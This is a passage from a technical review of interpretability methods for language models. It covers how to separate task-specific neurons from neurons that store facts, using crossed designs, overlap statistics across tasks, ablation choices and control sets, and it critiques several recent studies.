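| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Different, same head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

In Qwen3-8B, the rankings had to agree on the head because the search covered only one. The exact match in Qwen3.5-4B is more impressive because the search covered nine heads, which contain many hundreds of dimensions.

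Kadir and colleagues suggest that the rankings disagree because several dimensions carry overlapping versions of the same signal. Zeroing one would then have little effect, even though each has a high information gain. The contrast with arithmetic prompts may also contribute. Those prompts contain no record of a domain and address, so a dimension that only responds to the presence of a record can rank first by information gain.

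The new data in the last column pair internet host records from another source with trivia questions. On these data, even the dimension that both rankings put first was barely better than guessing. A unit can therefore separate two sets of prompts perfectly and affect the answer, yet fail to identify the task on other data. The test measures only how well the dimension separates the prompts, so the model may still use it on the new data. Classifiers that used all the dimensions of the selected heads did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.971 in every model.

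### Word form and meaning

The word "capital" can refer to a city, to money or to an upper-case letter. A neuron that responds to the word in all of these senses will be more active on questions about capitals than on questions about currencies, so it would look like a neuron for the capital-of relation.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how strongly MLP neurons respond to word form. They did not study tasks, but their design shows how to separate two properties that usually occur together. They compared sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither:

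| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

The study tested nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 words that have several meanings. For each pair of sentences, it measured the cosine similarity between a layer's neuron activations at the words being compared. In every model, the average similarity was higher for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning (0.117 versus 0.076 in LLaMA-2-70B).

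Suppose that sharing a word adds $L$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $S$. Ait Hou and Hwa subtract the similarity for synonyms from that for one word with two meanings, then divide by the range between sharing both and sharing neither. Under this assumption, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{L - S}{L + S}$$

and word form accounts for a share $L/(L+S) = (1+R)/2$ of the range. In LLaMA-2-70B, $R$ is 0.45, so word form accounts for nearly three quarters. In GPT-2, its share falls from about 87% in the first layer to about 65% in the last.

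These shares probably overstate the importance of word form. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers the similarity attributed to meaning. The calculation also assumes that sharing a word and sharing a meaning have separate, additive effects. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from additivity of less than 0.04 and consider them small, but the whole range in LLaMA-2-70B is only about 0.09. They also recorded activations at the word itself, where its form should matter most. Word form could matter less at the end of a prompt, where researchers often look for task-specific neurons.

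They also looked for individual neurons that distinguish a word's meanings, using a Cohen's $d$ above 2 as the threshold. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons in each layer met this threshold for a typical word. They then replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each meaning of 53 words.

| Ablated neurons | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
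|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Same response to both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for meaning B clearly affect that meaning more. The result for meaning A is less convincing, because random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences even more, though in the opposite direction.

The problem persists with sparse autoencoder features. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the features active on a word responded about equally to both of its meanings. However, such a feature doesn't always represent the word's form. One of the paper's main examples responds to 232 different words and is active on almost half of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word.

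Researchers can apply the same idea to the wording of a task. They could ask for "the capital of France" and for "the city where France has its government", and add sentences about a French company raising capital. A neuron for the capital-of relation should be active on both questions, whereas a neuron for the word "capital" should be active on the first question and the sentences about money. Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with translated prompts, which changed the words but kept the relation.

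### Crossing tasks with facts

The same two-by-two design can separate tasks from facts. In task A, the model recalls a capital from memory, and in task B, it copies the capital from a passage. We run both tasks with France and with Japan. The table gives invented average activations for three neurons.

| Neuron | A, France | A, Japan | B, France | B, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
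| F | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| M | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a_{AF}$ for the average in task A with France, and similarly for the other cells. The main effect of the task is the difference between the tasks, averaged over the facts. The main effect of the fact is the difference between the facts, averaged over the tasks. The interaction measures how much the effect of the task depends on the fact, and is the same quantity as the non-linear excess that Google DeepMind measured for first names and surnames:

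$$\text{task} = \frac{a_{AF} + a_{AJ}}{2} - \frac{a_{BF} + a_{BJ}}{2}$$

$$\text{fact} = \frac{a_{AF} + a_{BF}}{2} - \frac{a_{AJ} + a_{BJ}}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (a_{AF} - a_{BF}) - (a_{AJ} - a_{BJ})$$

| Neuron | Task | Fact | Interaction | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | Recall, for either country |
| F | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | France, in either task |
| M | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Recall of France's capital only |

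The difference of means between the two tasks is the main effect of the task. It is 1.8 for T and 1.5 for M, so a researcher who keeps every neuron above 1 would call both task neurons. But M is inactive when the model recalls Japan's capital, which the researcher would see only by checking the interaction or looking at each country separately.

Balanced prompts at least exclude F. If the researcher used only France for task A and only Japan for task B, T and F would both score 1.8, and M would have the highest score, 3.0.

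Using many countries pushes a neuron like M down the ranking, but it does not help with a neuron that activates at 3.0 when the model recalls the capital of any of 25 European countries and is otherwise inactive. That neuron would still score 1.5, so the researcher needs to check whether the task's effect on a neuron is similar across countries.

One way is to score each neuron by its smallest task effect for any country. T keeps its score of 1.8, while F and M fall to 0. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar rule in three of their localizers, scoring each unit by its lowest t-value over all pairs of target and control sets. But a single noisy comparison can exclude a neuron. When Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the selection ten times on different parts of the data, the units selected by this rule passed a test on the held-out prompts 5 to 7 times, compared with at least 8 for the simpler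 localizers. The effects of ablating these units were not credibly different from the effects of ablating those selected by the simpler rule.

Showing that a neuron has no interaction also takes more data than finding a main effect. With $n$ prompts in each cell and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the main effects and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. If $\sigma$ is 2 and there are 30 prompts per cell, the standard errors are about 0.37 and 0.73. T's task effect of 1.8 would be clear, but its interaction could plausibly be from −1.4 to 1.4. With 400 prompts per cell, the range would narrow to about ±0.4.

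Kadir and colleagues have data that come close to a crossed design. Some of their prompts contain a record and others don't, and some ask for an address while others ask something else. In one example, their classifier for Qwen3.5-4B gave these probabilities that the prompt involves network information:

| | Asks for the address | Asks something else |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.000 |
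| No record | 0.024 | 0.001 |

The interaction is 0.977, so the classifier resembles M and responds only to the combination of record and question. In both Gemma models, however, the classifiers flagged every question about an address even when there was no record, so they seem to respond mainly to the question. All these classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate on the original test data, but that data included no questions about an address without a record. The classifiers were trained on the output of whole attention heads, so the pattern partly reflects what they learned and may not hold for any single unit.

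Even a neuron with exactly T's pattern may respond to something other than recall. Copying prompts are longer because they contain a passage, so a neuron that is less active on long prompts would show the same pattern. Adding an irrelevant passage to the recall prompts would test this. The researcher would still need to ablate the neuron to check whether it affects the answer.

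## Do different tasks use different neurons?

A task-specific neuron should not turn up in a search for the neurons behind an unrelated task. Researchers can check this by running the same search on many tasks and comparing the lists of neurons. Related tasks share more neurons than unrelated ones, but the size of the difference depends on the method. Some of the overlap between related tasks may also come from shared content.

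### Overlap between 46 tasks

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fall into four domains, which they matched to four networks in the human brain. Eight language tasks test grammar, word forms and word categories. Twenty formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine physical tasks involve questions such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine social tasks involve questions such as how someone feels after winning a competition.

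Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate each MLP neuron's effect on the answer at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then compared the lists $A$ and $B$ for two tasks using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

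$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, the averages were 11.1% and 3.2%, so two lists of 1,311 neurons shared about 260 neurons when the tasks were in the same domain and about 80 when they were in different domains.

They also ablated the top neurons for one task while the model performed another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on a paired prompt with a different right answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

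| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The formal tasks dominate the averages because they make up 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks from the same domain. If the four domains had equal weight, the within-domain averages would be 11.4% and 19.1 points. Many formal tasks are also close variants of each other, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy drops was not statistically significant.

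The drops are large partly because the replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the neurons instead reduced accuracy within a domain by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the domain. The drops were still larger within domains than across them, so the separation does not depend on the type of ablation. But the smaller effects suggest that the models depend on these neurons less than the headline figure implies.

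Han and colleagues also found that only the language neurons were common in early layers, and suggest that the model parses the text before reasoning about it. The pattern may be partly due to their measuring activations at the last token. In three of the language tasks, the word that differs between the two prompts comes last, as in "The actresses" and "The actress", so activations at that token can differ as early as the first layer. In an arithmetic problem, the changed number comes earlier, and attention has to carry information about it to the last token before any neuron there can respond.

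### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two lists can also overlap by accident. If each is a random fraction $p$ of $N$ neurons, they have $p^2N$ neurons in common on average and contain $(2p - p^2)N$ neurons together. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2N}{(2p-p^2)N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random lists, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would have an expected overlap of 0.05%. The top 0.1% lists for tasks from different domains overlap by 3.0%, which is 60 times as much. In the smallest of the six models, tasks from different domains share about 80 of these neurons, while two random lists would share one or two. The table shows the overlaps that Han and colleagues measured at different cut-offs, alongside those expected by chance.

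| Neurons kept | Expected by chance | Across domains | Within domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Tasks from different domains therefore share some neurons. The separation weakens with longer lists, and at 5% the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them.

The formula assumes that all neurons are equally likely to appear on a list. If only some neurons can strongly affect the output at the last token, regardless of the task, lists will overlap more even if the tasks have nothing else in common. For example, two lists drawn at random from the same 1.7% of the model's neurons would overlap by 3.0%.

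Chance overlap matters most when the lists are long. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to run language models on small devices by loading only some of the neurons. They ranked the MLP neurons of Llama-3.2-3B by the size of their activations on question answering, summarization and translation, and kept the top 40% for each task. The lists for different tasks overlapped by 24% to 26%. They take this as proof that each task activates its own set of neurons.

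The description of this measurement does not define overlap. If overlap means the Jaccard index, two random lists would overlap by 0.4/1.6, or 25%, so the result is what chance would give. If it means the share of one list that also appears on the other, chance would give 40%, and the tasks would have to share fewer neurons than random lists do. This seems unlikely, because many neurons are strongly active on almost any text.

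Kabakibo and colleagues also report that the top 40% of neurons for different tasks overlap by 68% to 72%, which they take as evidence that all tasks share a core of neurons. The choice of measure cannot explain the gap between the two results, because two lists that share 70% of their neurons have a Jaccard index of 54%. Lists from different groups of prompts for the same task overlapped by 59% to 70%, no more than the 68% to 72% for different tasks, although these lists are noisier because each group had only ten prompts. Neither result is good evidence that the tasks have their own neurons.

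Loading the selected neurons preserved much more accuracy than loading random ones, but this may only show that highly active neurons matter. Loading the neurons selected for translation and measuring how well the model summarizes would be a better test of specificity.

### Controls for shared content

Tasks in the same domain also have similar content. The physical tasks mention objects and materials, and the social tasks mention people and feelings. To address this, Han and colleagues first repeated their analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of pairs on the language tasks, but in only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts.

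In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. In the six large models, the ratio was between 3.5 and 5.9. The paper argues that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words, so if shared content alone were enough to separate the reasoning domains, they should have separated in GPT-2 too.

However, if a model gives the same answer to both prompts, there is little difference in output for attribution patching to explain, and the scores may be mostly noise. We would then expect little structure in GPT-2 whether the neurons in the large models respond to operations or to content. The large models also have roughly 200 to 1,000 times as many parameters, so they probably represent content in more detail. A closer control would be to give one of the large models the same physical scenes and ask it to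 copy a word from them.

Han and colleagues then measured how similar the prompts for different tasks were, using four measures that range from shared vocabulary to sentence embeddings, vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. They sorted the tasks into four groups by each measure and compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. Groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78, while groups based on the best similarity measure, a sentence-embedding model called SBERT, scored 0.39.

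Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This excess was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations for three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 for SBERT, which captured the domains best. A better measure might therefore explain even more of the overlap.

The similarity measures also leave out the answers. All the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so a neuron that promotes a particular number could be on several of their lists without doing any arithmetic. Prompt format may be another reason why the physical tasks had the highest overlap with other domains, since seven of the nine use a template with two worked examples and three of the social tasks use a similar one.

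The study provides good evidence that tasks in different domains rely on partly different neurons, but it does not test whether the neurons for tasks differ from the neurons for facts. None of its four domains is factual recall. One language task requires knowing what category sapphires belong to, and the physical tasks require some knowledge of materials, but the study never uses the same fact in two tasks.

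### Circuits for ten language tasks

Hanna and colleagues found less separation. They compared five "formal" tasks with five "functional" ones. The formal tasks are about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and correspond to the language domain in the study of 46 tasks, not to formal reasoning. The functional tasks use language to work something out, such as which object is in a box, or to recall a fact, such as a country's capital.

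The researchers searched five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for circuits made of edges, the connections between attention heads, MLP layers, and the model's input and output. For each task, they kept the fewest top-ranked edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced the signals on all other edges with those from a different prompt. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.7% of the model's edges on average, while the circuit for remembering the colours of objects contained 3%.

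If the models had a single network for linguistic form, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and little with the functional ones. The median Jaccard index was 15% between two formal circuits, 11% between two functional circuits, and 11% between a formal and a functional circuit. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance. Two circuits with 0.7% and 3% of the edges would have an index of only 0.6% if their edges were chosen at random, and their difference in size limits the index to 24%.

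Every circuit included every MLP layer, and almost all the edges shared by all circuits connected one MLP layer to another. Removing these shared edges shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

Hanna and colleagues also tested how well each circuit performs the other tasks. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. For circuits tested on tasks from the other group, the medians were 1% and 5%. All four medians are low, but the formal tasks still formed their own group when the researchers clustered the tasks by these results.

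The comparison includes two factual recall tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital. Their circuits overlapped by 43%, and the two tasks formed a separate cluster when tested on each other's circuits. This suggests that recalling capitals uses partly different connections from tracking objects or comparing years. But both recall tasks use the same relation and facts, so the connections they share could serve recall in general, the capital-of relation, or individual countries. A task about currencies would help distinguish these possibilities.

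Several differences in method could explain why the study of 46 tasks found clearer separation. An edge shows that an MLP layer matters but not which of its neurons do, so two tasks can share an edge and still use different neurons. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from smaller units, but these were entries of each component's output vector, not MLP neurons. Those circuits were closer in size to their whole-component circuits, which contained about a quarter of the model. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by 14%.

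The rule for choosing a circuit's size also matters. Preserving 85% of performance can require many edges with weak effects, whereas Han and colleagues mostly looked at the neurons with the strongest effects. In their longest lists, overlap within domains was 1.4 times the overlap across domains, about the same ratio as for the circuits (15% to 11%).

The choice of tasks may also contribute. Han and colleagues used versions of all five formal tasks from the earlier study, but added three tests of agreement between determiners and nouns that are almost the same task. If these three overlapped with each other by 60%, the other 25 pairs of language tasks would average 3.9% overlap, compared with 9.9% for all 28 pairs. This would still be well above the 1.0% overlap with other domains. The low overlap between functional tasks is easier to explain, because this group combines several kinds of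 reasoning with factual recall.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. In the study of 46 tasks, the ratio was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in the 32-billion model, and 4.3 in the 123-billion model, so it did not increase steadily with size. Models below 8 billion parameters might still differ. Applying both methods to the same models and the five language tasks the studies share would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

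### Removing neurons shared by every task

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons specific to legal reasoning in seven models. They compared legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland with mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability, then zeroed the top 0.5% for each task.

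Zeroing the neurons selected for a task reduced accuracy on that task to almost zero in most cases, while zeroing random neurons usually did much less damage. In four of the models, zeroing the selected neurons also ruined performance on most of the other tasks. After the neurons that appeared on all seven task lists were removed, zeroing the remaining neurons on a list mainly affected the task they were selected for.

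| Model | Neurons per list | On all seven lists | Damage to other tasks before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) | Nearly all tasks |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) | Nearly all tasks |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) | Little |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) | Little |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | Little |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) | Most tasks |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) | Most tasks |

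Seven random lists of this length would almost never have a neuron in common. But the number of shared neurons does not predict how much damage spreads to other tasks. Gemma-3-12B has 1,310 shared neurons, and zeroing them along with the rest of one task's list left the other tasks largely intact. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing one task's full list damaged nearly every task, but leaving out the 316 shared neurons limited the damage to one task. The score multiplies by the activation, so some of those 316 may be on every list simply because they have very large activations on any text. Zeroing the shared neurons alone would show whether they cause the general damage.

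Many of these "neurons" are entries of the query, key and value vectors in the attention layers, not MLP neurons. The totals match the number of these entries plus the number of MLP neurons counted twice, as Liu and colleagues counted them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the influential units were concentrated among the queries and keys, which determine how much one token attends to another. The results for these two models may therefore reflect attention more than MLP neurons.

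The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. Five of the seven tasks are multiple-choice, yet zeroing the selected neurons often reduced accuracy below 1%, far worse than guessing. The models had probably stopped giving answers in the expected format. Even with no neurons zeroed, Gemma-4-E4B scored only 0.76% on the test of physical common sense, which has two options per question. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% on that test normally and 23% with its selected neurons zeroed.

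The three legal tasks shared relatively many neurons, and in three models, zeroing one legal task's neurons tended to reduce accuracy slightly on the others. Onami and colleagues suggest that some neurons contribute to legal reasoning across jurisdictions. But in four models, the neurons for the legal tasks also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, the other two multiple-choice tasks. The shared neurons may therefore help the model answer multiple-choice questions.

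### Pruning models for mathematics and code

Siam and colleagues used their standardized difference of means to rank the neurons of models specialized for mathematics or code, then deleted the lowest-ranked ones. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, deleting the lowest-ranked 10% reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 94.5% to 92.2%, and deleting 35% reduced it to 57.9%. In the equivalent code model, the same deletions reduced accuracy on a programming benchmark from 85.4% to 79.3% and 43.3%, respectively.

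Deleting random neurons did more damage at every level than deleting the lowest-ranked ones, and deleting about 10% of the neurons from the top of the ranking made performance collapse. The ranking therefore helps identify which neurons the models need for mathematics and code. However, the top neurons may include some that the model needs to write any coherent text. Deleting the lowest-ranked neurons also disrupted the text. With 30% deleted, the larger mathematics model repeated itself or failed to stop on 99.7% of problems, although it still answered 68.7% of all problems correctly.

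The study never compares mathematics with code, so it cannot show whether the two use different neurons. Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains do, which supports the decision to leave code out of the comparison for mathematics.

Further training also restored much of the lost performance. With 35% of its neurons deleted, the larger code model improved from 43.3% to 68.3%. The remaining neurons could evidently learn to do some of what the deleted neurons had done, so a drop in performance after deletion does not mean that only the deleted neurons could do the task.

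### What shared neurons could mean

A neuron that affects both agreement and judgments about emotions may help with something the model does in every task, such as putting an answer into the requested format. It may respond to content that the tasks share, such as the names in "Katherine can't help herself" and "Ali just won the competition". Or it may represent two unrelated features in superposition, one for each task.

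If shared neurons are general machinery, the same ones should appear on the lists for many tasks. The neurons that Onami and colleagues found on all seven lists fit this prediction, as do the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset. If the neurons instead respond to shared content, the overlap should shrink when researchers rewrite the prompts so that the tasks no longer share it.

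If superposition distributed features over the model's neurons at random, the neuron lists for two tasks would overlap only as much as chance predicts. Random superposition therefore cannot explain an overlap 60 times as large, but superposition could be part of the explanation if some neurons carry many more features than others.

Low overlap is not evidence against superposition either. A neuron might contribute strongly to arithmetic and weakly to judging emotions, so keeping only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task could select it for arithmetic alone. When Han and colleagues kept 5% of neurons, the overlap across domains rose from 3.0% to 10.2%, more than chance accounts for. We would expect this if many neurons make smaller contributions to several tasks.

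Ablating a shared neuron could impair both tasks whether the neuron is general-purpose or carries two features in superposition. The two cases differ in which other neurons are active with it. A general-purpose neuron's output vector should be useful by itself in both tasks. In superposition, the vector mixes the two features, so the model would rely on a different group of other neurons in each task to strengthen the relevant feature and cancel the other.

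## Testing whether task-specific and factual neurons have been separated

Suppose a researcher has one list of neurons that seem to carry out a task and another list that seem to store facts. Ablating the neurons on each list shows which prompts the model needs them for. Patching their activations into the model's run on a different prompt shows what effects they can cause. Both results depend on the value that replaces each neuron's normal activation.

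### Choosing the replacement value

In the crossed design, neuron T's activation averages 2.0 when the model recalls any country's capital and 0.2 when it copies one from a passage. In both tasks, neuron F's activation averages 1.9 when the prompt is about France and 0.1 when it is about another country. The table shows the activation each neuron would have under each kind of ablation while the model recalls France's capital.

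| Replacement | Neuron T | Neuron F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over recall prompts for 50 countries | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Mean over copying prompts for the same countries | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Value from recalling Japan's capital | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Value from copying France's capital | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Zero ablation removes both contributions, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Later layers may receive a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training. Hanna and colleagues note that a drop in performance could then come from this disruption rather than from losing what the unit contributed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a practical consequence. It built small submodels by ablating everything else, and zero ablation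 required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. Replacing T's activation with its average over recall prompts leaves it at 2.0, so the ablation changes nothing even if the model needs T on every recall prompt. Using the average over copying prompts lowers it to 0.2 and would reveal T's role.

Resample ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value on another prompt, called the donor. A donor with the same task but a different country changes only F, and a donor with the same country but a different task changes only T. Of these options, choosing donors this way best separates the two roles, because a randomly chosen donor would mix the two comparisons.

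However, the donor's value also carries information about the donor prompt, so it may push the model towards "Tokyo" as well as remove support for "Paris". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of harm spoofing. They replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, and attribute any extra damage from random replacements to spoofing. This method also misses neurons like T if researchers use only recall prompts, because the least harmful constant would be close to T's usual value.

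### Why zeroing some neurons harms everything

A neuron whose activation is always near 200 adds roughly the same large vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Zeroing the neuron removes the vector on all prompts, including those about capitals and arithmetic.

Because of normalization, removing the neuron also changes the strength of every other signal. Suppose the neuron's output vector has length 1, so it contributes a vector of length 200, and the rest of the stream has length 100 at right angles to it. The whole stream has length $\sqrt{200^2 + 100^2} \approx 224$. Each later layer divides its input by a number proportional to this length. Removing the neuron reduces the length to 100, so every other signal reaches the next layer about 2.2 times as strong as before.

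Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to measure how far an ablation moves a neuron. They take two prompts with opposite right answers, on which the neuron has activations $a$ and $a'$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its activation on the other prompt. For a neuron with activations of 206 on the first prompt and 200 on the second, zeroing it on the first prompt is a dose of about −68, which moves it about 34 times as far as swapping the two values would. On the second prompt, zeroing is a dose of about +68, because it moves the neuron away from 206.

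Mean ablation is usually much milder, but it can also overshoot when the two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. With donors drawn equally from both classes, resample ablation gave doses clustered near 1 and −1. About half of these ablations changed little and the others were nearly full swaps, so an average over them describes neither group well.

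### Controls for the size and place of the ablation

A drop in accuracy means little without a comparison set of the same size. Different comparison sets rule out different explanations.

| Control set | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers | Ablating this many neurons in these layers always does harm |
| Neurons matched for activation size and output length | Any change of this size to the residual stream does harm |
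| Neurons with scores near zero | The ranking does not identify the neurons that matter |
| Neurons selected with an unrelated contrast | Neurons that respond strongly to any difference in text do harm |

The random neurons should come from the same layers as the listed neurons, because some layers matter for everything. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) found that ablating neurons in the bottom layer of GPT2-XL greatly impaired recall of all the memorized texts tested. If a list contains many bottom-layer neurons and the controls come from the whole model, the list will look important for any task.

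Replacing neuron $j$'s activation $a_j$ with $v_j$ changes the residual stream by a vector of length $\lvert a_j - v_j\rvert\,\lVert w_j\rVert$, where $w_j$ is the neuron's output vector. A researcher can use this length to match the sizes of ablations neuron by neuron. Matching individual neurons is not enough if the selected neurons' output vectors point the same way. A hundred changes of length 1 add up to a change of length 100 if they are aligned, but to only about 10 if their directions are random. It is therefore worth matching the length of the combined change too.

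Low-ranked controls should have scores close to zero, not large negative scores like those of the bottom coordinates in Jamaa and colleagues' experiment. If the ranking is useful, harm should also decline gradually down the list, so intervening on the top 100 neurons should do more harm than intervening on the next 100.

Several random sets are needed to judge whether a difference is unusual. By chance alone, the selected set would do more harm than all of 19 random sets 1 time in 20. With four random sets, this would happen 1 time in 5, so a result from one model and one task would not be convincing on its own.

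### The double dissociation

To test whether neurons store a fact, naming a capital ("The capital of France is") is better paired with checking one ("Paris is the capital of France. True or false?") than with copying one, because naming and checking both require the fact but use different operations. Copying is a poor second task because the model can copy "Paris" from a passage without knowing France's capital.

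The researcher divides the facts about the countries into chosen facts for selecting neurons and held-out facts for testing. They select neurons specific to the checking task by contrasting checking with naming on the chosen facts. They select factual neurons by contrasting prompts about the chosen facts with prompts about different countries, in both tasks. The test prompts should use new wording, because neurons for the chosen facts can't be tested on held-out facts.

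The table gives invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Ablated set | Checking, chosen facts | Checking, other facts | Naming, chosen facts | Naming, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, for checking | 31 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Factual, for the chosen facts | 28 | 3 | 29 | 2 |
| Mixed | 30 | 15 | 16 | 2 |
| Matched controls | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two middle columns show the double dissociation. The task-specific set impairs checking on facts that played no part in selection, but leaves the model able to name the chosen facts. The factual set impairs naming of the chosen facts and leaves checking on the other facts intact. The first result alone would be less convincing, because checking might be easier to disrupt than naming. The second result counts against that explanation, because a set that disrupts naming should then disrupt checking too.

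Writing $D$ for the drop in accuracy, two scores summarize each row:

$$\text{task score} = D(\text{checking, other}) - D(\text{naming, other})$$

$$\text{fact score} = D(\text{naming, chosen}) - D(\text{naming, other})$$

The two values are 28 and 1 for the task-specific set, 1 and 27 for the factual set, and 13 and 14 for the mixed set. Subtracting the drop for naming other facts removes damage that affects everything equally.

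Several results would refute the separation. If disabling the supposed task set impaired checking only on the chosen facts, the set's role in checking would depend on those facts. If disabling it also impaired naming on the other facts, the set might serve recall, the capital-of relation or language in general. If disabling the supposed factual set impaired other facts as much as the chosen ones, the set would not store the chosen facts specifically. If disabling it impaired the chosen facts in only one task, its neurons might respond to the combination of that task and those facts. The separation would also fail if matched controls produced the same pattern.

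The mixed row could come from a list that contains some task neurons and some factual ones, or from neurons that each carry both features in superposition. Splitting the list can help distinguish these cases. If different neurons have the two roles, some split should produce one part with a high task score and another with a high fact score. If each neuron carries both features, every part large enough to have an effect should impair both task performance and factual recall. The researcher should choose the split on one set of prompts and test it on another, because trying many splits will eventually produce one that separates the scores by chance.

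It takes more data to show that an ablation spares something than to show that it does harm. With 100 questions per cell, a fall from 80% to 78% is compatible with a true drop of up to about 13 points. With 2,000 questions, the upper limit is about 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after ablation narrows the range further. Measuring logit differences also helps, because the correct answer's lead over the alternatives can shrink a lot before the top answer changes.

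Han and colleagues found that ablating the neurons for one domain selectively damaged performance in that domain. When they read the models' answers, they saw that ablating language neurons mostly caused grammatical errors and left the reasoning intact, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A similar test with factual recall in place of one domain would show whether task-specific and factual neurons have been separated.

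Ahmad and colleagues found good candidates for the task-specific set. One is a neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that promotes words like "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". For 532 pairs of true and false statements, they swapped the neuron's activations between the two statements in each pair. This reduced the model's margin in favour of the right verdict by 53%. The neuron affects verdicts on many facts, so it is unlikely to store any one of them. They did not test whether the model could still name the same facts after the swap.

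### Patching the set into another prompt

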